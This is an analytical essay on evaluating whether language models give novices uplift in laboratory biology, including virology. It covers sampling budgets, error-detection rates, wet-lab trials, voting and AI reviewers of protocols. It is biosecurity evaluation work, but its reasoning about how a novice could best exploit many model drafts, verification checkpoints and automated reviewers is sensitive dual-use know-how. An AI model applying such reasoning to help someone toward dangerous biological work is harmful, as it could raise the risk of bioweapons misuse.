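BioLP-bench, another test of this kind, could be adapted to measure both rates. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it asks a model to find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and to ignore harmless changes. The harmless changes matter because a reader who objected to every change would catch all the fatal mistakes but would also reject protocols that work. The report gives scores between 12.5% and 25% for four models, again for naming the mistake. Researchers could estimate t and f by giving people some protocols with a fatal mistake and some with only harmless changes, then asking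 which they would use. However, mistakes planted by a person may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself.

Some studies have had experts assess AI-written protocols, but their designs leave the question open. In *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a computer system helped score 376 AI-written protocols, and experts reviewed and confirmed the final scores, so the study does not show how well the experts would have judged unaided. *LabCompiler* (2026) used thousands of protocols, many with planted errors, and had experts with three to five years of relevant experience audit a sample of the grades given by a language model. The experts' totals came within two percentage points of the model's, but totals can match even when individual grades differ, because grades that are too high can offset grades that are too low.

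In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts independently graded how AI agents reasoned about the likely results of experiments. Their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but the correlation fell to 0.65 on individual answers. An evaluator comparing models can average over many answers, which cancels much of the graders' error. A user choosing one of a hundred drafts can't average this way, so the lower figure is more relevant. Even that figure may be too high, since a hundred drafts from one model probably differ less in quality than answers from several models do.

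Experts can agree even less when they appraise research papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered the same multiple-choice questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With only three people per question, one dissenting answer lowers the figure sharply, so the study switched to another method.

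When two experts disagree about whether a protocol works, at least one must be wrong, so low agreement is a sign of frequent errors. High agreement is weaker evidence that the experts are right, because experts trained in the same way can share a mistaken belief. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who validate an automated grader against human experts to report the number of experts, their qualifications and their level of agreement. These details help readers judge a test score, but measuring how well a person would choose among a model's protocols also requires knowing which protocols actually work.

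### Can practical knowledge be put into words?

Errington's team often filled the gaps in a paper by writing to its authors, so at least some of the missing knowledge was easy enough to state. Whether such knowledge is generally that easy to state is an older dispute. A classic case is the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later five in North America. No one he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked at one.

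Even the scientists with working lasers did not fully understand what made them work. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to run, and gave up without knowing why it failed. Another laboratory thought the electrodes needed very precise machining, which proved too difficult. Yet a British laboratory had complete success with electrodes filed roughly to shape, as did an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. A reader of the instructions could therefore have wrongly rejected an adequate design. Missing practical knowledge can lower t as well as raise f.

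Some of what those papers left out could have been written down. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists admitted to Collins that they held things back. One said that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers, and one American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it when Collins wrote. The laboratory began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

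Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, extends this kind of argument to weapons. From studies of past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, she concludes that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. How a programme organized its work, managed its staff and let them learn from one another also mattered, and secrecy made all of this harder. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with her, she thinks AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Her evidence comes from organizations, though. It is harder to say what it implies for one person with a chatbot, who doesn't have to coordinate colleagues but can't learn from them either.

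In a paper for the research organization RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue by contrast that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They say that what people call tacit knowledge can be broken down into separate elements of technical success, which language models can describe in words. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who completed technically demanding chemistry with the help of online sources. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also thinks that models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

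Part of this disagreement is about definitions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, points out that knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words, so every successful explanation shrinks the category. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) more usefully divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and AI may hardly affect it. "Weak" tacit knowledge covers adjustments to a protocol that people could write down but usually don't. "Communal" knowledge is spread across people in different specialties. The paper predicts that AI assistants will help most with the last two.

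*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests models on the unwritten adjustments. It compares published protocols with the versions that working scientists created for their own use, and asks models to make similar changes. It has 149 tasks from nine areas of laboratory biology, and another language model grades the answers. A high score would support Brent and McKelvey on these adjustments, but it would not show whether a novice has the physical skill to carry them out.

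If a model puts more practical knowledge into words, more of its answers will be correct, which raises p. That does not make a reader better at telling the correct answers from the wrong ones, so even with a high-scoring model, much of this difficulty would remain. A novice could check each step against the model's description of how it should look when it goes well, but a faulty protocol may come with an equally fluent description. In the RAND study, Brent and McKelvey judged the accuracy of the models' guidance themselves, so those conversations are evidence about p rather than about what a novice would have accepted. Their Norwegian example concerns an untrained person, but he did not succeed by reading alone. According to the commentary's summary, he repeatedly ran into unexpected problems and had to work out what had gone wrong, so some of what he learned came from his own failed attempts.

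## Can a novice use the laboratory itself to check?

Someone who cannot judge a protocol by reading it can still carry it out and see whether it works. A novice therefore has two budgets. The sampling budget, k, is the number of answers they can draw from the model, each of which takes seconds and costs almost nothing. The second is the number of *physical attempts* they can make at carrying out a protocol in a laboratory, each of which takes hours or days and uses up materials. A novice could draw a hundred protocols in an afternoon but might have time to try only four. If they pick blindly, their chance of success depends on how many they can try and hardly at all on how many they can draw.

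A physical attempt is also a check, with its own true and false acceptance rates. Suppose a novice carries out a correct protocol properly half the time, and a reliable test then shows whether the experiment worked. The true acceptance rate, t, is therefore 0.5. The false acceptance rate, f, is close to zero, because a faulty protocol rarely gives the right result. The precision ceiling is then near 100%, compared with 49% for the skilled reader in the earlier table. But the novice would need many attempts to get near it. If each attempt uses a different protocol from the 5% model, it succeeds 2.5% of the time (half of 5%), so four attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, and a 50% chance takes 28 attempts.

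A better model would help this novice far more than a larger sampling budget would. If half of the model's protocols are correct, the same novice succeeds on a quarter of attempts and has a 68% chance of at least one success in four. These figures don't account for practice, which should improve the novice's technique. They also assume that a test exists and that the novice can get it done and read the result.

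### A trial with unlimited attempts

The best evidence on how novices fare in a real laboratory comes from a trial by Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research nonprofit. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks were accurate pipetting, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The main outcome was the share of people who completed a core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

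The researchers told participants what would count as success but not how to achieve it. Participants had to find their own protocols and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts at each task as time allowed. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff assessed them in mixed batches without knowing who had used a model.

| Task | Success with models | Success with internet only | Median attempts to succeed, with models | Median attempts to succeed, internet only |
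|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 5 | 8 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 3 | 4 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 2 | 2 |
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | – | – |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core sequence. Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. The researchers had planned for many more, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed about the study predicted 12% and 27%.

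The low completion rates left the trial with little statistical power. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If models had tripled the odds, for a rate of about 17%, it would have detected the effect 73% of the time.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical analysis and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, though access could also lower the success rate, and a tripling is unlikely. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than an analysis planned from the start.

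The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who came to nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 2.5% of the time. For all 153 participants, the corresponding probability was 5.9%, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so the result is only suggestive.

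### What the trial implies about sampling

Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the average participant's 37 sessions. People who succeeded at the tasks after pipetting typically needed two to four physical attempts. An evaluator could therefore defend a k in the hundreds by counting messages or a k of two to four by counting attempts. The smaller number seems more accurate for someone who cannot judge answers on the screen, because only a physical attempt would show them that an answer was wrong. The messages were also spread over five tasks, and many were probably follow-up questions rather than requests for a new protocol.

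The medians leave out everyone who never succeeded, and only about one in six novices ever succeeded at cloning. If every novice had the same chance of success on every attempt, a median of two attempts would mean a chance of at least 29% each time, and at least three-quarters of novices would have succeeded within four attempts. Some probably ran out of time or never made a proper attempt, and others may have had little chance however often they tried.

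Ability seems to have varied a lot. Five of the nine people in the internet group who succeeded at virus production also succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of the whole group. If some novices are much more capable than others, extra attempts will mostly help the capable ones.

The trial gave novices several advantages. The researchers supplied a stocked laboratory, stated the success criteria and returned test results, including DNA sequencing within 24 hours. Someone working alone would have to obtain the equipment, work out which test to use and find a way to have it done. The tasks were also separate. Participants received ready-made DNA for the virus task, so a mistake in their own cloning could not spoil it. Even so, only about 6% completed the core sequence.

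In other ways the conditions were harsh. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions, which ended after eight weeks. A determined person might continue for much longer.

Even the researchers had trouble setting a fair pass mark. After the study, but before learning who was in which group, they lowered the mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level. Participants had received only small amounts of DNA, and the new mark matched what the researchers' own staff could achieve. A novice working alone would have no skilled staff's results to compare with and might abandon a protocol that was working as well as it could.

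Heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. An increase of one standard deviation in average use per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

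Token count is a poor measure of k. A long conversation about one protocol uses many tokens but may produce only one answer, which the model revises several times. Each reply depends on the earlier ones, so the replies are not independent samples. The finding is therefore at most weak evidence that drawing more answers would not have helped.

The cloning task gives a more specific sign that novices had trouble checking. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and a user who recognized the mistakes could have rejected them before acting on them. This result is consistent with Hong and colleagues' untested suggestion that novices may not recognize such errors. They also suggest that participants may not have known how to get the best out of the models.

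In a later analysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This means that p was low for the questions these novices asked. The finding is compatible with the hypothesis about recognizing errors, since bad advice does most harm to people who cannot tell that it is bad.

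### Why it matters when a failure shows

Even when a test exists, its value depends on how soon it shows that something has gone wrong. If a project has twenty steps, a novice gets each one right 95% of the time, and errors stay hidden, all twenty steps succeed 36% of the time (0.95^20). If each failure is visible at once and the novice may retry that step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). All twenty steps then succeed 95% of the time (0.9975^20), and the novice repeats only one step per project on average.

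| When a failure becomes visible | What the novice may repeat once | Chance that all twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing | 36% |
| At the end | The whole project | 59% |
| After every fifth step | The last five steps | 81% |
| After every step | That step | 95% |

A novice with only a final test could still reach 95%, but they might need up to seven complete runs, or 140 steps. They would also have little idea what to change between runs, because a failed final test could result from an error in any of the twenty steps.

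The calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. That is reasonable if the novice's hand slipped, but if the instructions for a step are wrong, following them again will fail again. If all the failures come from faulty instructions, a novice who retries the same instructions stays at a 36% chance of success, even with a perfect checkpoint after every step. A novice who asks the model for a new answer each time a step fails gets back to 95%. Here a larger sampling budget helps someone who cannot judge text, because the visible failure shows them which answer to discard. The budget can still be small, at two answers per step.

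Ambiguous results take away much of the benefit of checking. Suppose the novice misreads one result in five, whether the step worked or not, and always keeps the result of the second try. They repeat four or five steps on average, most of which had worked the first time, and the chance that all twenty succeed falls from 95% to 65%. If their readings are no better than coin tosses, they repeat ten steps on average and the chance falls back to 36%.

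### A failure that the daily checks missed

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, contains a real example of late failure. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make common laboratory bacteria produce a chosen protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five only the internet. The procedure took three days, with a daily check that mostly involved seeing whether the bacteria had grown. Anyone who failed a check could make a second attempt, and a specialist offered help to people who were stuck.

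On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT and one of the five without it passed the checks on all three days. After second attempts, the totals were four and three. Visible checks and a single retry had therefore raised the number who passed from four to seven. But when the researchers tested those seven samples for the protein, they found it in only five. The other two samples came from one person in each group.

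The person with ChatGPT who failed this way had got through all three days on the first attempt. The rules allowed a second attempt only after a failure on one of those days, so they did not get one. Someone working alone could try again after a late failure, but would know to do so only if they had the final test done, which required a mass spectrometer, a specialized instrument for identifying molecules. Without the test, they would have had good reason to think the experiment had worked.

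The study had ten participants and involved help from specialists, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made a difference, but it does show that a check can be easy to read and still measure the wrong thing. Growing bacteria suggest that the procedure is on track but do not prove that the bacteria are making the protein. In the formula, this means the daily checks had a false acceptance rate above zero.

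Other errors were obvious at once. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Noticing this takes no training, but the mistake still confused the volunteers and left them without the right instruction. Whether a novice catches an error therefore depends partly on the kind of error, which a single average for f would not show. The researchers suggest that future studies could use mislabelled samples or incomplete materials to create problems that are hard to diagnose without AI.

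They also discuss persistence, which is the best argument against assuming that a novice gets only a few attempts. They suggest that a highly dedicated person might have only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. With that much persistence, the novice from the start of this section, whose attempts succeed 2.5% of the time, would eventually succeed 72% of the time, after an average of 29 attempts. At three days per attempt, this would take about three months. The estimate assumes a new protocol for every attempt, enough money for materials and a final test that the novice can always read. If any of these is missing, the chance could be far lower.

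### Can a model read the result?

A novice who cannot interpret a result could show it to a model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests that imitate this. The questions combine text with images of problems a novice might meet, such as possible contamination or an instrument reading. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and in mid-2025 models outscored them for the first time.

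Real laboratory results may be messier than the images used to test models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI created it because tests based on images from scientific papers can miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

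A model that reads results well would make each physical attempt more informative, but only for people who think to show it their results. In Hong's trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. The number of images people uploaded did not predict success at cell culture, although the models of 2025 may not have read them well.

AISI has also run its own wet-lab studies, in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard tasks. Those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. This appears to conflict with Hong's finding on heavy use, but the wide confidence interval in that trial is compatible with a real benefit. It is also unclear whether heavier use caused the success, because people whose experiments are going well may have more to ask about. AISI does not report the number of participants or the success rate of a comparison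 group, so its result shows that some novices can succeed with a model's help, but not how many would have succeeded without it.

AISI reports that non-experts who used models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group using only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also grades AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that an essential part is missing, and it has tried some of them in a laboratory to check the grades. These tested protocols could supply the working and failing examples that researchers need to measure t and f for readers.

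### What newer models might change

No one seems to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using models from 2026. Such trials are slow compared with the pace of AI development. Luca Righetti, a co-author of Hong's trial, described it in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti thinks staffing is a bigger obstacle than cost and proposes running a trial about every six months.

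Righetti also warns that such trials measure a model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it, so they may underestimate what a model could do for people who have had longer to learn to use it or have better tools built around it. Righetti says researchers do not yet know whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate effects in the real world.

Some evidence suggests that novices would now get better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice than mid-2025 models. In their example, the older model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while the newer one gets both right. A novice with the newer model could therefore avoid some of the mistakes that held people back in the trial, without being any better at spotting them.

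If p is high enough, the sampling budget matters little. Suppose 90% of a model's protocols are correct and the novice carries out a correct protocol properly only half the time. A novice who draws one protocol and tries it four times succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 91% if they draw a new protocol for each attempt. The novice's technique is now the main obstacle, and a developer could not support an inability claim by pointing out that novices are bad at choosing between answers.

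## Can voting or a second AI do the checking?

The case for giving novices a small sampling budget assumes that they must choose among a model's answers themselves, but software could choose for them. A simple program could pick the most common answer, or a second model could review the drafts. Many models also check their own work before they reply. If any of these methods works well in biology, a novice with a hundred drafts could do much better than the formula predicts for someone who cannot judge them. It would then be unsafe to claim that a model cannot help a novice on the basis of one answer.

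### When a majority vote finds the right answer

Voting requires no knowledge of biology, but whether it helps depends on p and on how often the model repeats each wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of five wrong answers 12% of the time. It answers another question correctly 5% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and its other answers are all different. The table shows how often the most common answer is correct, with ties broken at random.

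| Correct answer | Most common wrong answer | One answer | Vote of 10 | Vote of 100 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 40% | 73% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 4% | Almost 0% | 99.4% |

On the second question, voting almost never picks a correct answer, even though a hundred answers almost always include one. The wrong answer would get about 30 votes and the correct one about five, so the result would look decisive and the novice would have no warning that it was wrong.

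Voting can pick the correct answer even when p is low. If the model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and each of 95 wrong answers 1% of the time, the most common answer in a thousand samples will almost always be the correct one. Evaluators therefore cannot work out consensus@k from p alone. They have to count how often each answer appears, which they can do with the samples they already drew to estimate pass@k.

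Voting only works when matching answers can be identified. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, which have a few options, and for mathematics problems, which usually have a single number as the answer. But two laboratory protocols can both work despite differing in wording, order and materials, and a working protocol can differ from a failing one in a single quantity. A program that compared the texts would treat the first pair as different answers and might treat the second pair as the same answer. No one seems to have published a test of voting on free-form laboratory protocols.

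Voting on each decision in a protocol, instead of on the whole text, could in principle help a novice a lot. Suppose a protocol involves ten decisions, each with one right and one wrong option, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A single draft gets all ten right 11% of the time. If the novice draws eleven drafts and takes the majority choice at each decision, all ten are right 89% of the time.

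This calculation assumes that the model favours the right option at every decision. If it favours the wrong one at any decision, the combined protocol will nearly always contain that mistake. The calculation also assumes that all the drafts follow the same plan, so that their decisions line up. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) points out that a step can be appropriate by itself but incompatible with the steps before it. Combining the most popular version of each step might therefore produce a protocol that appears in none of the drafts and cannot work. Working out which steps belong together takes some knowledge of biology, so a novice would probably have to ask a model to do it.

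Voting is therefore realistic for a novice with a short factual question, but much less so for one who needs a complete protocol. Many biology tests are multiple choice, so a consensus score on them may reflect a method that the novice could not use on the longer answers they need. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company turned 108 multiple-choice questions about failed protocols into short-answer ones because this made the test harder and more realistic.

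### Why several AI reviewers can share a mistake

A model that reviews drafts has true and false acceptance rates like any other checker. A novice could also ask several models and go with the majority. As with repeated checks by one person, this helps much only if the models' mistakes are independent. Iyengar tested this with eight AI judges on a Llama model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

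On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more judges. In fact, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were. Some wrong answers convince almost any judge, so adding another judge does little to catch them.

Adding judges can even lower the precision ceiling. The ceiling depends on the ratio t/f, and Iyengar proves that extra judges lower it exactly when they increase f by a larger factor than t. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to the majority of nine multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.05 and that of correct answers by 1.03. This did little harm, since the average ceiling across problems stayed at about 72% and the success rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

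Extra judges can help even if they raise f. If they raised f from 0.4 to 0.5 and t from 0.6 to 0.9, the ratio t/f would rise from 1.5 to 1.8, and the user would be better off despite accepting more wrong answers.

Extra judges did help on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Taking the majority of nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 answers to choose from, this added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate. GPQA is closer to biology than MATH-500, but its questions are still multiple choice, so it is hard to say which benchmark better predicts the effect of adding protocol reviewers.

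The best way to choose an answer also varied between the two tests. On MATH-500, a score that combined many judges and other scoring models picked a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges' accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA, the same score was correct only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single judge. Iyengar recommends trying the options on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong. A novice usually has no protocols known to work or fail, so they would have to rely on someone else's tests to learn which reviewer to trust.

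The simplest option for a novice is to ask the model that wrote a protocol to review it. That model may still lack the knowledge it lacked when writing, and it may also favour its own work. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, in which models adapt published protocols to new experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra graded all the answers, and Claude Opus 5 then regraded those for 20 of the tasks. Claude gave its own answers 10.6 percentage points more than GPT had, and other models' answers between 2.5 and 7.3 points more. The larger increase may not be favouritism, because Claude's answers also got the highest marks from GPT, and a more lenient grader may have found more in them to reward. Both graders also had a marking scheme, which a novice could not give to a reviewer.

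### How well models review protocols

On *BenchBench-Protocol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% with one answer per task, and 75.3% when graders used the marking scheme to pick the best of its ten answers. An AI reviewer that chose as well without the scheme would raise the user's score by the same 16 points. However, the researchers found that models did comparatively badly on tasks that depend on judging which approach an expert would consider best, and a reviewer needs much the same ability to choose among ten plausible protocols.

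The low BioLP-bench scores in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* came from open-weight models, none of which was among the strongest of 2026. Igor Ivanov published BioLP-bench in 2024, and later tests are larger or more realistic. *BioProBench* contains more than 550,000 tasks built from 27,000 human-written protocols, and reports that ten models generally understood protocols well but did much worse on harder tasks. *LabCompiler* includes real mistakes from protocols by student teams in the iGEM synthetic biology competition, each paired with an expert-corrected version. Researchers could use such pairs to measure t and f.

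Shao and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate both rates. They gave models short protocols, about half of which contained an error planted by a language model, and recorded which protocols the models flagged. They also trained their own reviewer, BioPRM. The table converts four of their results into acceptance rates and shows the resulting precision ceilings for a model whose protocols are right 5% or 50% of the time.

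| Reviewer | t | f | t/f | Ceiling if p = 5% | Ceiling if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 10% | 67% |
| GPT-6-luna | 0.57 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 11% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 2.4 | 11% | 71% |
| BioPRM | 0.91 | 0.20 | 4.4 | 19% | 82% |

The general-purpose models rejected a third to a half of the sound protocols and accepted about a quarter of the flawed ones. If the writer is right 5% of the time, even the specialized reviewer would leave a novice with a wrong protocol four times in five. The ratios are not clearly better than the rough values of 1.7 and 4 that Zhang's data suggested for novices' own confidence, although those came from a very different test.

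These rates could be too pessimistic, because neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-6-luna is its developer's strongest model, and a novice could use a better one. The reported results also imply that the general-purpose models were tested on a different mix of sound and flawed protocols than BioPRM was, so their results are only roughly comparable with BioPRM's.

The rates may also be too optimistic. No protocol had more than seven steps, and Shao and colleagues trained BioPRM on planted errors like those in the test. BioPRM did worst on errors where a step depends on something that no earlier step has provided, finding and correctly classifying only 49% of them. Such errors may be more common in longer protocols. The labels also record whether a protocol is consistent on paper, and nobody tested whether the protocols worked in practice. The researchers present BioPRM as support for expert review,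 not as a way to certify that an experiment will succeed.

The strongest evidence that a second AI can do the checking comes from software, where Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested an AI selector that recovered most of the possible gain. But the selector could inspect the code that each fix had to work with, and a reviewer of lab protocols has no equally complete description of the laboratory.

### Explaining a failure and predicting one

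Models score much better on tests of troubleshooting. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok matched the human baseline of 79% on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about failed experiments. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Grok scored 54% and human experts scored 22%, although xAI cautions that such baselines probably underestimate people with experience of the exact procedure. Less than a year earlier, every model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* had scored below the expert mark on TroubleshootingBench.

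A high troubleshooting score does not show that a model can review untried protocols well, because the questions describe experiments already known to have failed. A model could explain most failures after seeing them and still have approved the same protocols beforehand. These scores are more relevant to a novice who has already tried a protocol and needs to know why it failed.

Predicting a result is closer to what a reviewer does. OpenAI's Labwork Bench measures how well models link changes in real laboratory protocols to their effects on the outcome. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences model that OpenAI offers only to approved organizations, scored 63.2%, and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Models can therefore predict a good deal about experiments without running them. But a single score does not separate t from f, and predicting the effect of one change is easier than predicting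 whether a whole protocol will work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs used the model to develop detailed plans and outside experts assessed them. Anthropic concluded that the model "does not yet distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones" well enough to replace an expert. Graders saw cases where a participant proposed an idea that could not work and the model elaborated on it without objecting. Other experts who tested the model found that it stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps. A novice who asked this model whether a plan was sound might therefore get a more detailed version of a bad plan.

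In another trial, twelve PhD-level biologists used the model to write a protocol for a published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The participants' protocols contained 4.3 of these mistakes on average, and every protocol had at least one. When the model worked alone with a wider set of tools, its five protocols averaged 4.0 mistakes, with between three and five in each. Neither the model's own checking nor a trained biologist's removed every fatal mistake. Anthropic does not report whether the five protocols contained the same mistakes. That information would help show whether comparing the protocols could have exposed any.

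Several experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this impression may partly reflect how hard it is to notice errors outside one's own field. If so, novices' opinions of an AI reviewer are weak evidence of its quality.

In its later assessments, Anthropic is less confident that its models fall short, but it still cites their weak judgement. In June 2026, it called its conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the model that followed in September, finds that most of Anthropic's case rests on the model's failure to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. This is similar to the earlier remark about workable approaches.

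Those conclusions concern whether a model could replace rare experts on a well-resourced team. A novice needs much less from a reviewer, since any reviewer with a higher t/f than the novice's would help. The conclusions are therefore good evidence that AI review does not yet make a novice equivalent to an expert, but they do not show that it fails to help a novice at all.

### When one answer already contains many

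A user who asks once may still benefit from many attempts. Reasoning models write out long working before they reply, and in it they can abandon an approach that fails and start again. Some products also run several copies of a model on the same question before giving a single reply. The user may never learn how many candidate answers the system rejected.

Suppose a product draws ten hidden drafts from the 5% model and reviews them as well as GPT-6-luna did in the test above. By the formula for verified success, the one answer it shows would be right about 10% of the time, or about 18% with a reviewer as good as BioPRM. The novice would get this benefit without judging anything, and an evaluator who had tested only the ordinary version of the model would still put the chance of a right answer at 5%.

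The amount of hidden work can be large. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 Pro runs with "roughly an order of magnitude higher inference budget", or about ten times as much computing per answer. Each reply is not necessarily the best of ten samples, because a system can use the same computing for one long chain of reasoning. But OpenAI expected the extra computing to matter, and GPT-5.5 Pro did better on virology and other risk-related tests than GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which had extra training in other areas of biology.

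Hidden checking has the same limits as visible checking. If a model cannot detect that a step is wrong, ten times as much reasoning may only produce a more thorough defence of that step. More computing also does not guarantee that the model will better indicate how far to trust an answer. xAI measured the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam for two versions of Grok 4.20. The gap was 0.19 for the version with a single agent and 0.26 for the version with several agents working together, where 0 would be perfect.

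A budget of k = 1 therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies what produces the one answer. The description should cover the model version, reasoning setting, available tools, number of agents, and any automatic selection among drafts. *BenchBench-Protocol* ran every model at its highest reasoning setting with internet access and listed the settings, so readers know what produced each answer. xAI reports its tests of dangerous capabilities only for the single-agent version of Grok, although users can also choose a version with several agents. Grok's 79% on ProtocolQA may therefore understate what some users get from a single question.

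If a novice can select a stronger mode from a menu, a claim that the model cannot help novices should be based on tests of that mode. The mode's extra computing already raises p, so the evaluator should not also raise k to account for it. Ten answers from GPT-5.5 Pro use about as much computing as a hundred answers from the standard model.

Evaluators can treat voting and AI review in the same way. Asking a second model to check a protocol takes no laboratory skill, so it would be unfair to rule it out for a novice. But using pass@k would mean assuming that the novice has a perfect reviewer. Evaluators could instead run the whole procedure, including the drafts, the review and the final choice, and report how often the selected protocol is correct. That figure is p for a novice who uses the procedure once and trusts the result.

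## Why do experts with a laboratory call for a larger budget?

An expert with a laboratory can make better use of a hundred answers than a novice can. The expert can reject more of the bad answers by reading them, and each physical attempt takes fewer resources and gives a clearer result. The expert can also often work out why an attempt failed and tell the model before asking again. Some people have only the expertise or only the laboratory. A retired biologist may read critically but have nowhere to work, and a technician who runs tests every day may not spot a bad plan. The effect of each advantage is therefore worth estimating separately.

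### Fewer failures for each success

Suppose someone draws 100 protocols from the model that is right 5% of the time. On average, 5 work and 95 do not. The skilled reader from the earlier table (t = 0.9, f = 0.05) keeps 4.5 of the working protocols and 4.75 of the faulty ones. About half of the protocols they keep work, so they need about two physical attempts for each success. A reader who cannot tell the protocols apart needs about twenty. If each attempt takes three days, as the procedure in the Los Alamos study did, the skilled reader needs about six days for each success and the other reader needs about two months.

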